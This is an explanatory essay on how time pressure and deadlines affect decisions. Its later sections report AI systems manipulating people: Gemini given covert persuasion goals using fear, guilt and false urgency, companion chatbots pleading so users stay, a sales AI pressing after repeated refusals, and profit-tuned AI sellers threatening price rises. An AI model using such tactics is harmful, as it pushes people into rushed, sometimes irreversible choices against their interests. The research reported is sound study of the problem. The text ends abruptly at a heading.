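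Compared with no time rule, a 20-second pause changed what people chose and made them less likely to pick a tempting but worse option. In one test, participants chose between two bowls of jelly beans, the larger of which looked more tempting but offered worse odds. Among those made to wait, 18% chose the larger bowl, compared with 28% of those with no time rule and 34% of those who were hurried. The difference between the hurried group and the group with no time rule was small enough to be due to chance.

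### People who need longer

The average effect of a deadline can obscure which people it harms. In *Risk, Time Pressure, and Selection Effects*, Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018) gave 379 people in Munich two sets of 24 choices between lotteries. For one set, they allowed far more time than participants needed. For the other, they set limits a fifth below the median time in pilot sessions and counted any unanswered choice as the worst possible result.

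The ninety people who ran out of time under a time limit had made better decisions than the others when they had ample time. Without the pressure, they took 324 seconds to answer the set of questions, and their choices had an average expected loss of €1.08 each, compared with 221 seconds and €1.21 for everyone else. Under the limit, their average expected loss rose to €2.29, while the others' barely changed, at €1.22. The slower group still chose better on the early questions but had too little time left for the later ones.

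The time limit therefore did the most harm to the people who took the most care. The size of that harm depends on the penalty for not answering, which was severe here. A shopper who misses a discount deadline loses only the discount. But someone who knows she is slow may give up her usual care to meet a deadline, and then the harm comes from what she agrees to.

People who run out of time are hard to identify in advance. Those who did scored slightly lower on a timed reasoning test and were slightly less confident in their ability to cope with difficulties. They did not differ from the others on any of the five main personality traits, and much of the variation remained unexplained. A safeguard that gave extra time only to people who seemed to need it would probably miss many of them.

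The same finding makes other studies harder to interpret, because an experiment that discards late answers can discard its most careful participants, leaving a hurried group made up mainly of people who decide quickly anyway. Kocher and colleagues mention a well-known set of experiments on cooperation in which this kind of rule excluded about half the participants. Kirchler and colleagues lost at most 2.5% of the hurried group this way in any block of questions.

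Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to behavior in jobs such as trading, because people who cope badly with pressure tend to avoid those jobs. Kocher and colleagues think this is less of a problem for time-limited consumer offers. Shoppers seldom choose to face a deadline, so in that respect they resemble volunteers randomly assigned to time pressure in an experiment.

### Defaults

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing, such as insurance added to a booking by a pre-ticked box. Time pressure could make people more likely to accept defaults, since leaving the box ticked is quickest.

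*The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) examines how decision time changes the effect of defaults on charitable donations. In the first experiment, 122 people learned either that they would donate a ten-cent bonus unless they clicked on a smiley face, or that they would keep it unless they clicked. The researchers timed their decisions. In later experiments, they imposed time limits, some as short as two seconds. Across four experiments and several pilots, making donation the default increased donations when people decided quickly, but made little or no difference when they took longer.

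The drift-diffusion model offers one way to understand this result. Suppose the evidence favours neither option, so that v = 0, and the default gives the tally a head start of 0.3 towards "yes". The probability of "yes" is then 0.5 + 0.3/a. A person who requires a = 2 says yes 65% of the time. A hurried person with a = 1 says yes 80% of the time, because the same head start covers more of the distance to the boundary. In this example, hurry only amplifies an existing bias.

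Two earlier experiments had found no such effect. In one, on light bulbs, quick deciders took around 20 seconds and slow ones around a minute. In the other, on hotel amenities, the experimenters advised some people to take at least a minute, but people took four and a half to five minutes with or without the advice. White and colleagues argue that neither experiment made anyone decide fast enough. If they are right, the effect could disappear once a person has 20 seconds to think, so a checkout page with a ten-second countdown and a ticked box might produce it, but a deadline at midnight would not.

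The effect appeared even when participants did not know that their time was short. An AI system that schedules decisions can therefore make people rely on a form's defaults by delivering the form late, even if nobody mentions a deadline. The finding is weaker evidence about invented deadlines, because a false timer does not reduce the time a buyer has and can affect her only through her belief in it.

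### From seconds to days

These experiments used time limits of two seconds to two minutes, so their results cannot simply be extrapolated to the deadlines that matter most for irreversible decisions, which run from hours to weeks.

Ordóñez and colleagues found that people judge time pressure in proportion to the task, which is one reason to expect some similarity between the effects of short and long deadlines. A patient who wants ten days and gets five may feel about as pressed as a volunteer who wants ten seconds and gets five, though their decisions may not suffer equally.

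The main difference is what people can do with the time. A volunteer with ten more seconds can only think, while a patient with ten more days can sleep, ask her optician, read about complications, get a second opinion, or find that another clinic has turned her down as unsuitable. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence arrives steadily while a person is deciding, but over days it arrives in separate pieces. If the second opinion arrives on Wednesday, a patient with a Tuesday deadline has to decide without it, so moving the deadline from Monday to Tuesday doesn't help her.

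Extra days can also go unused. Someone with two weeks to decide might think about the choice for only ten minutes on the last evening, in which case an earlier deadline would have done her little harm. Experiments that make people wait a few seconds at a screen cannot show how they would use a month to decide.

The safest finding to generalize is that people with too little time for a task tend to do it less well, look at less information and contradict themselves more often. We don't know how large this effect is over days, but it probably depends on what the person would have found out with more time. For a buyer, much of that information would be about what else is on offer.

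### How an expiring offer stops people looking

In *Search Deterrence* (2016), the economists Mark Armstrong and Jidong Zhou studied sales techniques that make it harder or more expensive for buyers to come back after looking elsewhere. An expiring offer is the extreme case, since the buyer can't come back at all. In their theory, buyers end up with products that suit them less even when they reason well, without panic or confusion.

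For example, suppose the clinic's offer is worth 60 to the woman after subtracting the price. There is one other clinic, and before she enquires, she knows only that its offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. Enquiring takes time and trouble, which reduces her payoff by 5.

If the first offer stays open, she can enquire and then take the better of the two. The rival offer has a 60% chance of being worth less than 60, in which case she goes back to the first clinic, and a 40% chance of being worth more, in which case it is worth 80 on average. Searching is therefore worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 80 − 5 = 63, which is more than 60, so she searches.

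If the first offer expires when she leaves, leaving means taking whatever the rival offers. That is worth 50 on average, or 45 after the cost of enquiring, so she accepts the 60. Given the deadline, this is the right decision, and more time to think about the two options would not change it. The deadline still leaves her 3 worse off on average, and in four cases out of ten it keeps her from a better clinic.

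The deadline changes the buyer's choice only if the first offer is good but not excellent. With these numbers, she searches if an open offer is worth less than about 68, or if an expiring offer is worth less than 45. For offers between those values, the deadline makes her accept at once instead of searching.

| Value of the first offer | If it stays open | If it expires |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | She searches, and comes back 40% of the time. | She searches, and cannot come back. |
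| 60 | She searches, and comes back 60% of the time. | She accepts. |
| 80 | She accepts. | She accepts. |

The first row shows how an expiring offer can lose the seller a sale. A mildly interested buyer leaves, though she would have bought from the clinic if the rival had disappointed her. Suppose buyers' valuations of the clinic's offer are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The clinic then sells to 55% of them whether or not its offer expires, because the sales a deadline gains among buyers in the middle of that range equal those it loses among buyers at the bottom. The clinic gains overall only if it can identify the buyers in the middle and set deadlines just for them. A human salesperson does this by judging how keen a customer sounds, and a chat assistant that asks questions before quoting a price could do the same.

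Resentment can lose the seller more sales. In the example, accepting is worth 15 more than walking away, so a buyer would refuse on principle only if her dislike of the pressure outweighed that 15. She might also infer from the deadline that the clinic fears comparison with its rivals, and expect more from them as a result.

A price that rises for buyers who return, like the one the clinic's assistant quoted, is a milder technique than an expiring offer and can earn the clinic more. If the first offer is worth 60 today but only 50 tomorrow, searching is worth 57.5, so the woman accepts today. Any increase of more than about 5 is enough to stop her searching. With buyers spread evenly as before, the clinic still sells to 55% of them, but it can earn more because about one in ten of all buyers comes back and pays the extra 10.

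Armstrong and Zhou found that under fairly mild conditions a seller profits from discouraging buyers from shopping around, but sellers can all be worse off if they all do it. Buyers end up with less suitable products and often pay more. Their theory also explains how a deadline can arise without anybody announcing one. A customer who leaves and comes back has probably found nothing better, so the seller can charge her more. If buyers expect this, they see little point in looking elsewhere, and the seller's first offer works much like an expiring one.

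In *Market Culture* (2009), the economists Muriel Niederle and Alvin Roth tested expiring offers in a laboratory labour market. Firms and applicants contracted too early, which produced worse matches, when firms could make such offers and applicants could not back out after accepting. Both conditions mattered, because an expiring offer puts much less pressure on an applicant who can accept it and keep looking.

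The same is true of the woman at the clinic. If she can accept the offer, enquire at the other clinic and cancel without charge, her choice is worth 63 again, whether or not the first clinic's offer really expires at midnight. This works only if she can finish enquiring before her right to cancel runs out and before the surgeon operates.

### How common false timers are

A false countdown timer imposes the same choice on anyone who believes it, although the offer remains open after the timer runs out. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) used software to search about 11,000 shopping websites and found urgency messages on 437 of them, or about 4%. Some were countdown timers, and others were notices of a limited-time offer that gave no end time.

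The researchers recorded what happened on pages with timers to find offers that did not expire when the timer ran out. They found 157 deceptive timers on 140 websites, which were a little over 1% of the shops in the survey but about a third of those that used urgency messages.

These figures are seven years old. They also count websites rather than shoppers, so a false timer on a very popular site affects more people than the total suggests. The method detects only one kind of manipulated urgency, the false timer displayed on a page. It would miss a shop that raises its price at midnight purely to hurry people, because that shop's timer is accurate. It would also miss a chat assistant that mentions a deadline to one customer, because the assistant displays no timer to record.

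Counting timers doesn't show whether they work. The time limits in Payne's and Kirchler's experiments were real, and people who ignored them lost the chance to gather information or to be paid. Even so, people with a seven-second limit gambled when facing losses about as often as those with no limit. A shopper who knows that a timer is false can ignore it without losing anything.

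## AI systems that press people to hurry

Somebody has to put a countdown timer on a web page, but a language model can produce a deadline that nobody wrote, in a conversation that only one customer sees. This makes the deadline's origin harder to trace. The deadline could come from the business's instructions, training that rewarded sales, the human sales talk the model learned from, or data about the customer.

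### Four routes to an urgent reply

The simplest way to make an AI system press people to hurry is to instruct it to. A business that deploys a language model usually gives it a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the customer's first message and that the customer doesn't normally see. The eye clinic could use this prompt to tell its assistant to stress how soon prices will rise. When Akbulut and colleagues told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to use particular manipulative tactics in conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave the model only a view to promote, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation, 8.8% of its replies still did. A clinic that only asks for more bookings might therefore get some manipulation too. Outsiders can rarely read the system prompts of commercial assistants, so we don't know how many businesses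 ask for urgency.

Optimisation can lead AI systems to press people to hurry without being prompted to. In the haggling simulations described earlier, some AI sellers tuned for profit threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed soon. The evidence from products in use is less direct. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, studied a Chinese matchmaking platform where an AI consultant sells memberships to parents seeking a partner for their adult child. They redesigned the score used to grade its conversations, giving more weight to qualities associated with sales. The new score penalises an agent that keeps selling after three refusals, but it does not penalise urgency alone. Engineers who revise an assistant's prompts to raise such a score could make it press users harder to hurry without meaning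 to. This is an inference, as Chen and colleagues do not report that it happened.

The role of imitation is also largely inferred. Language models learn from human writing, including plenty of sales talk. According to Chen and colleagues, the platform's human agents universally used scarcity once a parent was ready to discuss the price. A model trained on transcripts of their successful sales could learn to claim scarcity when closing a sale. But imitation alone may not produce much manipulation in other settings. Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulated policy conversations, with a second model playing the participant. When they asked Gemini only to help the participant decide, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic. This rose to 22.3% when they gave it a covert goal, and to 64.5% when they told it to manipulate.

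An AI system could use personal data to decide whom to hurry and when. The shopping system described earlier already chose for each user whether a notification should stress urgency, though it did not look for weaknesses. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether models exploit such weaknesses. It is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that their developers have long since replaced. Another model played the target and was given a personality, such as an anxious person susceptible to urgent offers of a quick solution. When the persuading models could see such a weakness, they adapted their unethical tactics to it and used them more intensely, even when the goal was harmless. They also used more of these tactics when the researchers put them under pressure, such as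 a time limit or a penalty for failure.

Liu and colleagues did not test human targets, so their results do not show that a real anxious person would have hurried. The idea that a commercial system could learn the best moment to press someone is also an inference, but the data it would need exist. Chen and colleagues mention elderly parents with limited digital skills who made impulsive purchases late at night. A system that recorded the time of each sale could detect that pattern without any data on tiredness or age.

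### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments for Google DeepMind, with separate ones on public policy, finance and health in the United States (3,749 participants), the United Kingdom (3,590) and India (2,762).

Participants first rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal and argued for one side. In about half of these conversations, the researchers "steered" the model by telling it to use manipulative tactics. In the unsteered half, they told it not to deceive.

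Afterwards, participants gave their opinions again and made choices that seemed to involve real money. In the policy experiments, they could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a bonus on their strategy. In the health experiments, they could trade a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

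The table gives two of the results. "Switched sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

| Outcome | Cards | Unsteered model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides, policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money, policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
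| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective in finance, the only subject in which talking to it significantly increased the share of people who committed money. In health, the unsteered model was no better than the cards at getting people to switch, and worse at strengthening a preference they already had. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made its conversation stiff, and participants rated it more repetitive and less helpful on that subject. The health cards may also have been unusually persuasive because they were written as reviews by other users.

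Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more likely to commit money or take some other action, although the conversations strengthened their existing beliefs less often.

These experiments cannot show how much of the model's influence came from manipulation. Unlike a card, a chatbot can answer questions, and Akbulut and colleagues think this may have helped people engage with the details of the investments. To separate this effect from manipulation, they would have needed another group of participants who talked to an AI with no covert goal. In Google DeepMind's summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) also cautions that behaviour in this controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour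 outside it.

### Whether false urgency appeared and worked

Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight tactics, including "false urgency or scarcity", which they defined as pressuring someone to decide or act by emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity. Despite its name, the definition does not require the deadline to be false, so it might include a forceful reminder of a real deadline. It might also exclude a false deadline mentioned only in passing.

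False urgency was less common than the top three tactics, which were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and blaming or disparaging an out-group. At least one of the eight tactics appeared in 8.8% of unsteered replies and 30.3% of steered ones, so the shares with false urgency can't have been higher than that and were probably much lower.

A low rate per reply can still affect many people. If 8.8% of replies contained a tactic and each reply were independent of the others, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The tactics probably cluster in particular conversations, which would make the share lower.

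The experiments provide little evidence of how often an AI seller would use urgency, because Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the AI judge that did the counting. An AI has far more chances to tell someone to act tonight in a conversation about investments than in one about railway funding, and finance was the subject in which the model influenced people most.

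The count is also uncertain because the tactics are hard to recognise. The AI judge matched expert labels on 94.8% of a set of clear examples, but on a harder set it matched ordinary raters' labels only 57.3% of the time. When experts reviewed a few of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and their agreement with the ordinary raters was slightly below zero.

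The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues also do not show whether urgency changed people's beliefs or behaviour. They describe significant links to belief change only for four other tactics. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. No tactic was significantly linked to what people did afterwards, such as signing a petition or donating. Even a clear link for urgency would have been hard to interpret, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to hear it.

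### Why more manipulation did not bring more success

In the policy experiments, steering more than tripled the share of replies with a manipulative tactic, but the share of people who switched sides rose only from 46% to 49%, which could be chance. One possible reason for the small rise is that some tactics put people off, as the results for fear and guilt suggest. Another is that "success" included every change of mind, whatever caused it. If the model's arguments had already persuaded most of the people who could be persuaded, adding guilt would have persuaded few more.

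The links between tactics and beliefs could also arise because people's beliefs affect which tactics a model uses. A model might use fear or guilt mainly when someone resists its arguments, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are. Akbulut and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Steering did make a difference in health, where 55% of people switched sides after a steered conversation and 41% after an unsteered one. In finance, steering did not significantly change how many people switched, but it led more people to strengthen their existing preferences. Counting tactics measures how often a model attempts manipulation, so developers need a separate test of whether the attempts succeed. A model that rarely mentions deadlines could still do great harm if people act on the ones it mentions.

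### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

Other audits have checked chatbots for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. In May 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, published a catalogue of 37 dark patterns in chatbots. Auditors can use such a catalogue to decide what to look for, but they still have to measure how common each pattern is and how it affects people.

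Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye. The researchers used GPT-4o to write the user's side of short conversations, sent each app 200 goodbyes, and classified the replies.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. (The paper's abstract gives 43%, but the counts for the individual apps work out to 37.4%.) The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, a well-being service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, which fits the idea that commercial incentives encourage these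 messages. But it is only one app, and an audit of replies cannot show whether they came from instructions, from training or from the character a chatbot was playing, since users create many of the characters on Character.ai.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people. Each participant chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received one of six replies, after which they were free to leave. Those who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies, which included pleading and pretending to grab the user's arm, kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

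The researchers attributed the effect of the "one more thing" message largely to curiosity, and some of the extra messages in every manipulative condition to anger. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to one of these manipulative messages. About three-quarters of these participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, as if leaving would be rude.

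The most effective message also caused the least offence. Only 4% of the people who replied to it reacted negatively, compared with 33% of those who replied to the chatbot that pretended to grab their arm. A company or regulator that relied on complaints to find manipulation would probably notice the arm-grabbing before the more effective message.

These apps prolong a conversation, whereas a false deadline cuts a decision short, but both can act on a person who is trying to leave. A customer who tells the clinic's assistant that she wants to sleep on it is saying goodbye. If the assistant replies that the price ends at midnight, it discourages her from looking elsewhere just as she is about to do so. De Freitas and colleagues' results make it plausible that such a message would have an effect, but they don't show how large, because agreeing to surgery is a much bigger decision than staying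 in a chat for another minute.

### Scarcity at the close of a sale

The decision in Chen and colleagues' matchmaking conversations comes closer to one with consequences. Parents were deciding whether to pay for the service, at prices from ¥469 for a month to ¥1,688 for a year. Half of the successful conversations with human agents later showed signs that the buyer had lost trust, and 43% mentioned a refund.

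The data can't show whether the scarcity claims caused this regret, because every agent used scarcity and there were no unhurried sales for comparison. The parents might instead have lost trust because the matches were disappointing. Also, an AI model labelled the stages of trust in these conversations, and no human checked its labels.

The refunds still matter for how a business trains its assistant. If the business counts a sale as a success on the day of payment, the sale will look the same in the training data whether the parent is delighted or asks for a refund a week later. A tactic that produces many quick sales and many refunds would then look better than it is.

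The platform's AI consultant did not use pressure skilfully. The researchers read ten of its conversations closely. None ended in a sale, and in six the AI kept trying to sell after the parent had refused at least three times. In a larger set, it sent an average of 25 messages at the closing stage, compared with 4.5 for human agents. This comparison favours the humans, because their conversations came from completed sales.

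Another 60 conversations, all with human agents, were scored on a five-point scale for pacing, meaning how well the agent judged when to press on and when to pause. Each extra point was associated with about three times the odds of a sale, after adjusting for the length of the conversation. This might give businesses a reason to teach their AI to press people less, though Chen and colleagues warn that a willing customer can make any agent's pacing look good. An agent could also score well while using a well-timed deadline, which a customer might find harder to resist than a clumsy one.

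The AI consultant's worst fault was repeating itself over a whole conversation, which a test of single replies would have missed. When the researchers compared its next reply with a human agent's at 50 points in successful conversations, the AI's reply was better 19 times, worse 19 times and tied 12 times. An auditor who checks single replies for urgency could miss pressure in the same way, because a deadline that may be useful information at first is pressure by the tenth mention.

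### Persuasion without a deadline

AI systems can be very persuasive without hurrying anyone. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants and people with an incentive to persuade. In other experiments, in the United States, Canada and Poland, AI agents persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Another study they cite, by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, found that factual detail mattered more to AI persuasion than tailoring the message to the person. Other studies have found larger benefits from tailoring, so researchers still dispute how much personal data matters.

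These findings make it less likely that an AI system needs urgency to influence people, but they provide little evidence about what urgency adds. A deadline can get a woman who already likes the idea of laser surgery to book tonight instead of asking another clinic tomorrow, without changing her opinion of the surgery. The operation cannot be reversed if her enthusiasm fades, whereas a voter's opinion of a policy can drift back over the following months.

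The strength of ordinary persuasion also makes a deadline's effect hard to measure. If an AI argues for surgery, mentions that the price expires at midnight, and gets more bookings than a leaflet does, the arguments alone might account for the whole difference. To measure the deadline's effect, researchers would need another group that heard the same arguments without the deadline.

### The missing experiment

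None of these researchers randomly varied whether an AI mentioned a deadline, and they measured only opinions, small bonuses, donations, extra minutes of chat and membership sales. The effect of AI-made deadlines on real, irreversible decisions about surgery, large transfers of money or the end of life is therefore unknown. It is also unknown how often current AI assistants mention deadlines and how many of those deadlines are true.

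The gap is partly due to ethics. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements because, they write, causing participants real harm would be indefensible. No ethics committee should let researchers give a false deadline to a patient deciding about an operation.

An experiment that reduces deadline pressure would be easier to justify than one that adds it. A clinic whose AI assistant already mentions a genuine price rise could stop the assistant from using it to press a randomly chosen half of customers, while still showing everyone the date in writing. The clinic could then compare how many people in each group booked, cancelled before surgery, or went to another clinic. If the less hurried group booked less often, the clinic would have to follow up with those who did not book, because some would have avoided an operation they did not want and others would have missed one that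 could have helped them.

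## Decisions made with or by AI against the clock

An AI system can rush a decision without mentioning a deadline. Suppose an eye clinic buys software that reads each patient's scans and recommends whether to operate, and a surgeon must approve every recommendation. If the software produces 60 recommendations an hour, the surgeon has one minute to judge whether each patient is suited to irreversible surgery before the queue starts to grow, even though nobody has made a false claim.

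Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents commonly produce steps and results faster than users can meaningfully review them. The user has to pursue their own goal, judge each step and foresee its consequences, while the agent keeps asking for permission to continue. Many users develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. They may also lose the skill to check the work, because they no longer do it themselves. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on research into older kinds of automation and on programmers' accounts of their own work, so their argument doesn't show how much harm time pressure alone causes.

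### Following advice under a timer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested how time pressure affects people taking advice from an AI. In the main experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes solving logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

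Some participants saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle. Others answered the puzzle themselves first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Half of the participants also saw two timers, one for the whole session and one suggesting 60 seconds per puzzle.

| AI advice | Average score, without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Poor advice followed, without and with timers |
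|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| Before the person answers | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| After a first answer | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

With timers on the screen, people who saw the AI's advice first were much more likely to follow poor advice, meaning any recommendation other than the best medicine. Their average score barely fell, because the advice was usually good and following it saved time. People without AI help lost far more accuracy. A hurried person may be right to rely more on an AI, but the danger is in cases where the AI is wrong and a slower person would have noticed.

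When the 60-second timer ran out, its numbers turned red and went negative, but participants could carry on. They still spent roughly 30% to 50% less time on each puzzle than people who saw no timers, depending on the kind of advice they had. This suggests that a timer can hurry people even when they are free to continue after it runs out, although the researchers had also told participants to treat as many patients as they could.

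People can keep hurrying after a time limit is removed. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the same researchers switched timers on and off every five minutes. Participants who had worked with timers kept up much of their speed after the timers disappeared. Perhaps because of this, the researchers found no significant increase in reliance on poor advice that came before the person's own answer.

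The timing of the pressure also matters. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, then saw AI advice. Giving them less time to revise their answer usually made them rely on the AI less. One explanation is that hurried people keep whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own.

### Experts under a countdown

Experts also rely on AI more when hurried, though the effect was modest in one study. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this once alone and again two weeks later with AI help, each time with a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Their reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer).

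The AI still helped overall. With it, hurried experts missed the true percentage by 12.2 points on average, compared with 13.6 points for unhurried experts working alone. But in about 7% of cases, experts' estimates moved from the correct side of a threshold used in genetic testing to the wrong side, in line with the AI's mistake. Overestimates that cross this threshold can lead to a false negative test result and the wrong treatment.

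The countdown did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make them worse. After a reversal, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it. Each average comes from only 19 cases, and some experts might have changed their minds on a second look anyway.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 members of the public judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They changed their answer after seeing the AI's in 17.7% of cases when the photographs vanished after two seconds, and in 14.8% when they had ten seconds. The shorter time did not significantly increase how often they accepted the AI's mistakes, but the AI made only two mistakes at each speed, too few to settle the question. Even with the AI's help, participants were right less than 80%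 of the time, while the AI alone was right 92.3% of the time.

A human reviewer can overturn correct advice as well as catch errors, which complicates the case for human review. *The PERFORM Study* compared AI models with trainee doctors on obstetrics and gynaecology cases. Under a time limit, the trainees' accuracy fell from 73.2% to 49.6%, while the models' fell from 76.9% to 67.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. The models' lead grew from about 4 percentage points to about 18. If a hospital gives doctors so little time that they do worse than the software, asking them to approve its output may add little protection.

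Experts can follow wrong advice even without a countdown. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The most experienced group rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Extra time would therefore not guarantee an independent judgement.

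### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is any design that interrupts a quick, automatic response and makes a person reason before accepting a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where examples include using checklists and requiring a doctor to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Another example is asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice.

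Among the hurried participants in Swaroop's experiment, answering before seeing the AI's advice cut the share of poor advice they followed from 59% to 44%. It also took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and the average scores, 0.76 and 0.74, did not differ significantly. At those speeds, a person answering first would complete about 22 puzzles in 20 minutes and score 17 points, compared with 29 puzzles and 22 points if the advice came first. That slowdown could do more harm than the errors it prevents in an emergency department, where patients may get worse while they wait, but an extra 14 seconds matters little for a single decision about surgery.

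The benefit of answering before seeing advice also depends on the person. On hard puzzles under time pressure, participants who tended to follow poor advice scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. Other participants scored about the same either way. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that a system could reserve the extra step for the people and cases that need it.

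Cognitive forcing can fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three versions of it did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Explanations are an alternative, but in another set of studies they reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. The most effective versions of cognitive forcing also tend to frustrate users, which gives businesses a reason to leave them out.

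Reviewers can give their own answer before seeing the AI's only if they can reach one alone. A surgeon can look at a scan before seeing the software's recommendation. But someone approving the fortieth step of an AI agent's plan may have no independent view to write down, and forming one could take longer than doing the task by hand.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Military targeting is the extreme case, because approving a strike can kill people within minutes. The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, analyses satellite images, drone footage, intelligence reports and other data to identify possible targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters,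 reports 13,500 American strikes in Iran and says Maven supported almost all of them.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. About 120 children died.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which is how long a single team would have for each if it reviewed them all that day, one after another and without breaks. Ten teams working in parallel could spend 14 minutes on each target, and 50 teams could spend 72 minutes. Spending four hours on each would take 167 teams working around the clock. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what happened. Planners may have reviewed many of the targets before the war began, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent checking the school.

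Accounts of AI's part in the Minab strike differ. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The headline mentions only AI, but the officials also blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. Newsweek also cited ignored warnings as a factor.

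Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role Claude had played and said that a human makes the final decision.

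These statements can all be true, because software can work as designed while its users trust it too much, and a human can make the final decision after a very brief look. Investigators would need to establish what the system showed its users, how old the information was and how long the users had to settle the matter. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

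If outdated images were the main problem, more time with the same images might not have saved the school. Someone would have had to obtain a newer image or ask people who knew the area, and a slower schedule helps only if reviewers use the extra time to do that. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Software could compare old and new images quickly, but reviewers might trust the automated check as readily as they trusted the original target.

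Supporters argue that AI makes targeting more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that introducing Maven did this. The rise in deaths alone does not show that AI was the cause, since heavier bombing could have the same effect.

### AI shoppers and scarcity

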